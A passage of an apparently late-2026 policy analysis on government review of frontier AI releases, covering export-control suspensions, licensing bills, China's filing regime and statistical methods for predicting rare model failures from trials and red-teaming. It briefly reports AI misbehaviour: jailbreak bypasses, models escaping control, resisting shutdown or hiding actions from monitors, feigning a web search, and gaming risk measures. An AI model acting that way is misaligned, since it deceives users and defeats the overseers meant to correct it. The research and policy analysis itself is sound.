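| CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | Yes, by giving its opinion of a model or its safeguards | No |
| NSA | Yes, for cyber abilities | Yes, by deciding whether a model is "covered" and helping to plan early access | Not under the order |
| Commerce Department leadership | Relies on CAISI | Consulted on the benchmark and framework | Yes, at least in practice, through export controls |
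| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, if the developer gives it access | It can give the developer its findings | No |

The roles the order assigns don't match the agencies' powers and experience well. The NSA decides whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered, but the order gives it no way to hold that model back. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market, yet the order only requires the other agencies to consult it, through the director of its standards institute. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI tested both Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6.

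CAISI gave its favorable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards as a tester. The decision to lift the controls belonged to the Commerce Department, which could also consider any other factors it chose.

### Export controls as a way to stop a release

The Commerce Department's main authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under the department's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. That probably explains why the June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department can act very quickly because it can write to a single company without first making a general rule.

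An export control is also badly suited to deciding on general release, because it depends on who receives something and where they come from. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to every American, including criminals, while cutting off hospitals in Canada. The next company to receive such an order might be able to check.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Fable 5's customers receive answers but never a copy of the model, so a company could argue that it isn't exporting the model to them. Anthropic and the government settled their dispute in 18 days, apparently before any court had considered the point. The export rules also generally exempt software and technology already published for anyone to use. The government would therefore have to act before a developer released a model's weights, which is the one kind of release that nobody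 can reverse.

### Licensing without a statute

Critics who usually disagree about regulation agree that this system amounts to de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says that the secret framework, the action against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6 do so together. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the pro-innovation Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

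The White House denies this. In July an official told CNBC that companies alone choose when and how widely to release their models, the same answer Axios had received about GPT-5.6. That is correct as a description of the order.

In practice, companies may not feel free to refuse a request after the suspension of Fable 5. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, its chief executive called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.

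The critics' description fits June and July better than the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic put Astra and Fable 5.2 on general release without any publicly known approval. The government seems to have kept control over restricted models for longer. One of CNBC's sources said in July that the government would have to approve the partners for future limited rollouts, and in September Anthropic was still "coordinating with the U.S. government" on who else could have Mythos 5.1. The government may now have more influence over who takes part in a trial than over when the trial ends.

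**Legal authority.** The order cites no specific statute. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system set up this way, and that the administration had to make the scheme voluntary. The government could answer that officials don't need a statute to ask for something, and that Congress did give them export controls. Each point is reasonable alone, but together they let officials use a law about foreign access to pressure a company over sales to Americans, which Congress never voted to let them control.

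There are good reasons to classify the benchmark's tasks. If they were published, attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score well or badly. But the government could still publish how officials choose trusted partners, how long each stage can last, and what a developer has to show before general release, because that wouldn't reveal the tasks.

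It may not have settled those rules, however. The Foundation for American Innovation claimed in June that the administration didn't seem to know what standards would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. Both spoke before officials finished the framework. It may have fixed some of these problems, but outsiders can't tell.

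Secrecy also weakens checks inside the companies. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* pointed out that most employees at AI companies don't have security clearances. A safety researcher who thought the government had cleared a dangerous model might not be allowed to see why.

With no public criteria, officials could reward friends and punish enemies without anyone being able to prove it. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family goes ahead. It doesn't claim that either has happened.

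Its worry draws on the administration's wider conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld another. The conflict also makes the June suspension hard to interpret. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that a different administration might have done the same. If the government had good reasons, publishing them would have helped its case.

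Just Security expects large developers to gain from the arrangement, because they have the best access to officials and can help write the rules. It cites a law firm that advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The evidence so far is mixed, since large companies got to read the framework first, but the two developers whose launches the government is known to have restricted are among the largest.

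A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can complain to the NSA, but the order creates no right enforceable in court. Export controls are almost as hard to challenge, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. Companies can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Customers who lose access have even fewer ways to challenge a decision.

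Defenders can fairly say that a court case takes months and a cyberattack can take hours. This justifies letting officials suspend a model before anyone can contest the decision, but not shielding the decision from challenge afterwards. Judges could hear such a challenge, since they already examine classified evidence in private in other national security cases. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, provided that the executive discloses its use of the power and courts can review it.

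## The view that a public regulator should license each release

A licence would require the developer to keep a model off the market until a public body approves it, whereas the temporary power that the Center for American Progress proposes would let a release go ahead unless an official steps in. In 2023, a bipartisan Senate framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Sam Altman told senators that year that he would form an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). By June 2026 his company was arguing against permanent government screening, but by December a licensing bill was before the Senate.

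### The case for a licence

Supporters of licensing think someone accountable to the public should decide whether to accept the risk of a frontier model, rather than a company with sales at stake or officials working in secret. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, uses the June suspension of Fable 5 as its example. The government acted after a jailbreak report reached officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations, while GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, stayed on sale. A regulator with published criteria would have had to apply them to both models or explain the difference. Sexton says he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto over releases, and that such a veto is "already the status quo".

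The other main argument is that licensing would make companies produce evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and concluded that much of what people know about drugs comes from evidence companies had to produce before they could sell them. A rich company can absorb a fine, so barring it from selling a product gives it a stronger reason to provide the evidence. OpenAI, for example, never said what refusal rate would have been too low for Astra, and a licensing body could have refused to consider the model until the company did.

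This argument holds even if the regulator is no wiser than the company, because the evidence would exist and other people could examine it.

AI Now is more cautious. It doesn't say whether the US needs a new AI agency, and it thinks approval suits finished applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might cause. This is a serious objection to licensing frontier models. The best reply is that a licence could cover only a few catastrophic harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave the rest to other laws.

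### How an application would run

Suppose a developer has tried out a model with 20 companies for two months and now wants to sell it to everyone. Under Sexton's plan, the developer would need approval if the model exceeded set levels of training and capability. Independent evaluators would have to determine whether the model was safe to release, using classified information where it mattered. AI Now would also want evidence of the model's benefits, since a regulator needs it to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

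Sexton names two possible testers. CAISI would have easier access to secrets but would be more exposed to pressure from the White House. Private auditors licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations, would be more independent of politicians but would be paid by the companies they audit.

Sexton wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get a model first, so the regulator could decide on approval twice, once before the trial and again before general release. If the model failed the review, the developer couldn't release it. Any decision to block or release would be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

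The plan sets no deadline for the regulator's decision and no process for a developer to appeal. Without a deadline, a regulator can refuse a model by never answering. The plan also doesn't specify what the two-month trial would have to show before the second approval. AI Now's study found that the FDA's power drops considerably once a product is on the market, which suggests that it is important to get this decision right the first time.

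### Who could block a release under the American bills

Members of Congress have proposed several answers to this question in 2026, and Anthropic has proposed one too. The main bill has been the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dates from the same week. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a third bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the outline has since become a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and also describes Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act.

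| Proposal | Who could block a release | On what showing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None needed to keep a model off the market, since release requires approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
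| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", or a preliminary one for a short-term order | In committee; Trahan has published a revised version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before an incident; afterwards the Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already occurred | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised changes |

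Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger overall, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act relies on private verifiers. Neither bill would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done so, but the revised version would not.

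Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Other negotiations are less advanced. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited Reuters as reporting that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies as well as a power to block models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

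The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's protections are adequate. The protections count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own policy uses a similar test, but under the bill an outsider would apply it. The reports are not tied to model launches, however, and Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block it.

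A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the department must hold it and decide within 30 days, and the government bears the burden of proof. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in court, but generally not a provisional one. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before the developer could ordinarily have challenged the order in court.

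The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" more broadly than the word "imminent" implies. The term covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a certain size. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone cause a deadly epidemic within two years. The risk is arguably present on the day of release, even though the epidemic isn't imminent. If courts accepted that reading, the Secretary could block many more models than the phrase "emergency order" suggests.

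The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made the June suspension harder, but perhaps not impossible, since officials could have cited another reason, such as foreign access.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to make its own case in court. The possible harm would have to be as large as under California's law and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

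In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

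After what happened in June, Anthropic understandably wants a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. A judge would also have made the government produce the technical analysis it never published. But in the epidemic example, the government would probably lose, because it would have to prove to a judge with no expertise in biology that the danger was imminent. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic has called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite it.

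Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would create a recall power rather than a rule for release. Covered incidents include an AI system causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without its developer or operator intending it. They also include a system resisting shutdown or hiding its actions from monitors, even if nobody gets hurt. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill would be useful alongside a licence, since some failures will only appear after release.

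### China's filing system

China already reviews many AI services before they launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. The procedure is formally a filing but works much like a licence, because companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so a government can evidently review many AI products.

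China's system also has published pass marks, which American and European policies mostly lack. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from a Chinese standards committee, companies were to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. At least 90% of a sample of its ordinary test answers also had to be acceptable. The 5% limit is a good idea for any regulator, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

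But the 31 risks are mainly about content. They include undermining "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and unfair commercial practices. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models with batches of questions, many about Xi Jinping and other politically sensitive subjects. The technical document told companies to pay attention to whether models could help create malware or biological or chemical weapons, deceive people, or copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for any of these risks, and a 90% mark would be far too low for them.

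China's system is therefore good evidence that prior review is practical, but weak evidence that it can catch dangerous capabilities. Chinese companies have come close to the American frontier under this system, which counts somewhat against the fear that any approval requirement would cripple an industry. But testing whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects is much quicker than testing whether it can hack into a power station, so a review for dangerous capabilities might delay releases more.

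### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American licence based on a model's political output would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The First Amendment makes courts very suspicious of prior restraints, rules that forbid speech until an official approves it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing scheme. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and decide quickly, and that a court must be able to rule promptly.

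It is unclear whether free-speech rules against prior restraint protect the release of a model. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion. Programmers read source code to understand other programmers' ideas, whereas hardly anyone reads model weights that way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A licence that depends on testing whether a hosted model can carry out cyberattacks looks easier to defend than one that stops researchers from publishing weights.

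Congress could lower the First Amendment risk by limiting the licence to dangerous abilities and giving developers prompt court review. AI Now suggests attaching the requirement to the sale of a product rather than its marketing, since marketing is more plainly speech. The FRONTIER Act could be vulnerable because it bars courts from reviewing most challenges to a provisional order, though companies can still argue that the power itself is unconstitutional. If releasing a model counts as speech, up to 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*.

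The wording of the standard matters too, because American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since 2024. If Congress told a regulator to approve "safe" models without defining the term, judges could end up deciding what it meant.

### Expertise, capture and delay

CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this one kind of test on one family of models would cost $1.4 million, nearly a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

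More money won't immediately produce good tests. In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework's most important requirements relied on methods that didn't exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control. The institute expected these methods to take years to develop. A regulator that started licensing now would have to use many tests from the companies applying for licences. That is a good reason to start with dangers that people can already measure, such as cyber abilities, and add others later.

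An industry can also capture its regulator when the regulator borrows the industry's tests. AI Now warns about staff moving between the FDA and drug companies, and about the agency having to discuss its budget with the companies whose fees pay for its reviews. It also says that regulatory hurdles have hindered competition. Large AI companies could afford a long application that would ruin a small competitor.

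Private verifiers have an even more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because a verifier must show that it is independent, and can lose its licence if a model it cleared turns out to be inadequately protected. But the bill gives verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) propose using government examiners first and adding accredited private ones only once a market exists that can resist capture. That order seems safer, if the government can hire enough people.

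Of the objections to licensing, delay affects companies most directly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. If each review took 90 days, the regulator would still have been reviewing 5.1 when 5.2 was ready. A regulator could give small updates a short review and save the full one for models with significantly greater abilities, but then it would need a reliable way to tell them apart before the full tests.

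The FRONTIER Act shows how easily a law can get its computing threshold wrong. It uses the same threshold as California's law and lets officials raise it but not lower it, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

### Models that never reach the gate

The model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face had not been released, so a release licence would not have applied to it. China's measures have the same gap, since they don't cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The AI Kill Switch Act appears to have it too, because it covers companies that make the system available to others.

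If approval is slow or uncertain, a licensing requirement gives a company more reason to keep its best model internal, where staff can still use it to write code and speed up the company's research. The public would then be safer from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control.

One reply is to start oversight before public release. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supported placing independent monitors inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use as well as release, but the Secretary must learn of a problem before issuing one.

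The SAFE AI Act deals with the gap most directly, since its evaluators would already be on site at the companies. But internal use has no launch date, and a model can act on a company's systems while still in training, so the evaluators would need continuing access and a rule for when a training run becomes a deployment. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

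These powers go well beyond licensing a product and would give officials a say in how companies do research. Supporters can reasonably answer that the most dangerous models may never become products. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

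## How far a small trial can predict rare harms at large scale

Whoever decides on a general release, whether a company, a security agency or a licensing body, has to use a trial to predict how a model will behave over far more requests, often billions. A model that caused no harm in the trial could still cause a lot at that scale. Researchers have found ways to improve these predictions, but most of their methods assume that the public will use the model much as the testers did.

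### What zero failures can show

Suppose each request has the same small chance p of causing a serious failure, and that requests are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. A single request goes well with probability 1 − p, so n requests all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

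(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

When a trial of n requests produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the trial would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

A trial of a million requests without a serious failure rules out failure rates above about 3 in a million. At a billion requests a week, that rate would produce 3,000 serious failures a week. The true number could also be zero, and the developer can't tell the two apart from the trial. To rule out more than one failure a week, the developer would need 3 billion requests without a serious failure, which is three weeks of traffic after general release.

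Real trials can be much smaller. If each of GPT-5.6's roughly 20 preview customers had sent 1,000 requests a day for 13 days without a failure, the true failure rate could still have been about 11,500 per billion requests. A company can accept that rate for rude answers but not for break-ins.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a safety measure worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model to avoid a particular security mistake when writing code. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and retrained models typically made no mistakes, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to confirm that it had. They also point out that GPT-6 Astra's system card reports a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automated reviewer.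 That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the number of samples. After 2,800 clean samples, the size of an earlier test they cite, the true rate could still be about 1 in 900.

### Where the assumptions break

The bound applies only to requests like those in the trial. Suppose 1 in 100,000 public requests comes from someone planning a cyberattack, and the model helps with half of them. At a billion requests a week, that is 5,000 serious failures, well above the supposed upper bound of 3,000. A trial with vetted defenders could run for years without producing one such failure.

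Requests in a trial aren't independent. A company that builds a model into its software may send nearly the same request thousands of times. If a failure depends entirely on how a company has set up the model, a trial with 20 companies has a sample size of 20, however many requests they send. If none of the 20 has a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of companies that would have one is about 14%. Adding companies would improve this evidence much more than running the same trial for longer.

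Predictions from a small trial are least reliable for attackers, because they choose their requests and try again when they fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

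Rewording a request can also make a model more likely to comply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama would comply about once in 8 million tries. They had another AI model rephrase the request 25 times without trying to trick Llama, and Llama complied with the most successful version 28% of the time. A developer that had sampled only the original wording would have thought the model extremely safe, even though an attacker could have found a working version in a few minutes.

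Finally, a trial can count only the failures that someone notices. If monitoring catches only half of them, zero observed failures in a million requests is compatible with a true rate of 6 in a million. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI learned of its model's part in the Hugging Face attack a week late.

### Forecasting from near misses

A trial contains more information than a count of failures, because some requests come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, used these near misses to predict failures that hadn't happened yet. Their method has four steps:

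1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 requests and estimate the probability that each will produce the harmful output. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000.
2. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a request is in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
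4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and read off the probability for the riskiest one.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then cause harm about 1 time in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 time in 60, even though the harm would almost never have appeared in the sample.

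Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For each set, they forecast the highest probability that any single request would elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

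These are good results for such small samples, but they don't extend to the scale of general release. The longest forecasts extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. If a trial has a million requests and general release brings a billion a week, the first week is 1,000 times the size of the trial, but a year is 52,000 times its size. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend further, though they didn't have the resources to check. To save computing, they mostly predicted the probability of one specified harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. They also assumed that requests after release would come from the same distribution as the sample, but acknowledged that real attackers may adapt.

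The closest thing to a replication is *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven open models tested, the forecast underestimated how likely the model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

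Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast fails when the riskiest kind of request is too rare to appear in the sample, because the line then describes only milder kinds. It can also fail when the true curve bends upwards beyond the sample. A trial with vetted users is likely to have the first problem, because vetting is meant to remove the riskiest requests. A reassuring forecast from such a trial is therefore only weak support for release, though a worrying one is still a good reason to delay.

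As a remedy, they propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. They warn, though, that a model trained to score well on a measure of risk may do so without becoming safer.

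### Other ways to estimate rare failures

Direct sampling becomes impractical for failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the real model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real one, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. The estimates can also replace the single-sentence shortcut in Jones's forecasts.

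Reichherzer and colleagues make a model's failures more frequent by reversing the effect of its safety training. They measure the failure rate where it is high and how fast it is changing there, then extrapolate back to the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

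That is more accurate than Jones's forecasts, but it gives only the rate of one known failure on specified prompts, not the worst result among requests nobody has thought of. Both amplification methods also need access to the model's internals or its full output probabilities, which outside testers, unlike the developer, often lack.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only a model's answers to estimate how often it gives runaway replies, which waste computing power. They work through increasingly severe cases. If a tenth of prompts produce long replies, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a tenth of those produce extreme ones, the extreme rate is 1 in 1,000. This took as few as 200 tests per model, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate the prompts artificially, so their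 probabilities are useful for comparing models but, as they say, don't estimate how often the public would see such failures.

OpenAI's simulations, like the one it ran for GPT-5.6 on past ChatGPT conversations, start from real public use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the rates of misbehaviour that such simulations predicted with the rates in real traffic after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

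The simulation's worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many rates barely changed. It was more useful where rates did change.

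Like any other sample, the simulation can miss rare catastrophic misuse. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. In a week with a billion conversations, that failure would occur 100 times. Their ChatGPT data also left out business accounts and developers who connect to the model through their own software, and serious attackers may well be among those developers.

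### What red-teaming adds

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to break a model's safeguards, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to do it. Both can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, but they can't measure how often those failures will happen, because the testers choose requests to cause trouble. Eshra and colleagues write that automated red-teaming shows where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is.

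Random samples of public use can therefore help estimate how many attacks a model will face, and red-teaming can help estimate the share that will succeed. A developer can multiply the two to estimate the number of successful attacks. Suppose 1 in 100,000 public requests is an attack, or 10,000 in a billion. If red-teamers launch 3,000 similar attacks and none succeeds, the 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 1 in 1,000, so at most about 10 of the 10,000 attacks would succeed. Reaching the same bound by random sampling alone would take 300 million requests with no successful attack.

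Planting attacks in a trial is probably the best answer to the sampling problem, but only if the planted attacks are similar to real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, points out that planted attacks measure a control's performance only on the mix of attacks that the testers chose. They don't show how common attacks will be or how attackers will adapt. Ordinary traffic can help with those questions, but it can't show that a control stops rare attacks that nobody has yet tried. Fable 5's testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, yet researchers at Amazon reported a narrower bypass within days of its launch.

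Even a long bounty that turns up no jailbreak can't establish that none exists. If finding a jailbreak were purely a matter of luck, 1,000 hours without one would be compatible with a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, public attackers who spent 10,000 hours on the model in its first week could find 30. This calculation simplifies, because hours of work aren't interchangeable, and one expert with a new idea may achieve more than a hundred amateurs.

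Searching for failures can also overstate a danger. Jones and colleagues note that an optimised search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A useful red-team report would therefore include how much skill and time it took to find each failure.

### When a pilot's evidence stops applying

Srivastava, of Johns Hopkins University, published a framework in November 2026 for deciding which AI pilots to expand. It is for organisations that use AI in their own work rather than for frontier developers, but it directly addresses the move from a trial to wider use. Under the framework, a company approves a use of AI "at a proposed operating scope", which includes what the system may do, how closely people check it, how many cases it handles and whom it affects. Expansion requires both acceptable remaining risk and evidence of a net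 benefit at the new scope. When the scope changes, the company must reassess which of its evidence still applies.

| Change between pilot and expansion | What the framework requires |
|---|---|
| The system gets more authority, for example acting instead of recommending | New evidence, since results from the pilot never carry over |
| People check its work less closely | New evidence, for the same reason |
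| It handles more cases | Pilot results carry over only up to six times the pilot's volume, at a discount, and only if the company states, justifies and evaluates that assumption |
| It may handle larger transactions | New evidence at the higher limit |

A company gets credit for a safety control only if it has tested the control within the past 180 days and the test applies at the new scope. If the evidence doesn't apply at that scope and nothing else is wrong, the company extends the pilot.

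One of Srivastava's invented cases shows why volume matters even when the model stays the same. A company's AI system handles 300 refunds a day in a pilot, and the company wants to raise this to 1,644. One refund in 100 is unsafe and would cost $200, and the company will accept losses of $300,000 a year. At pilot volume the expected loss is $219,000 a year, so the pilot passes without any checks. At the higher volume the expected loss is about $1.2 million, so the company has to stop 75% of the unsafe refunds. Its reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, which is only 31% of all unsafe refunds. They would need to check 1,451 a day to reach 75%.

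AI developers could easily run into the same trouble. Staff who can review every suspicious conversation from 20 trial customers won't be able to do so for millions of users, so general release would overwhelm monitoring that had worked in the trial.

For a frontier model, the volume rule would forbid a direct jump from a million requests a week to a billion. The developer would have to expand in at least four steps and gather new evidence at each. That seems a sensible way to find problems of scale, but less so for catastrophic misuse, which could happen at any step. Srivastava chose the sixfold limit himself rather than deriving it from data. His worked cases are all synthetic, and he says his thresholds still need testing in real organisations.

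### How long testers get

Under the EU's Code of Practice, "at least 20 business days" of access is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk (quoted in miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). miclchen's list of testing times, which miclchen compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked, shows that outside testers have usually had much less.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
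|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
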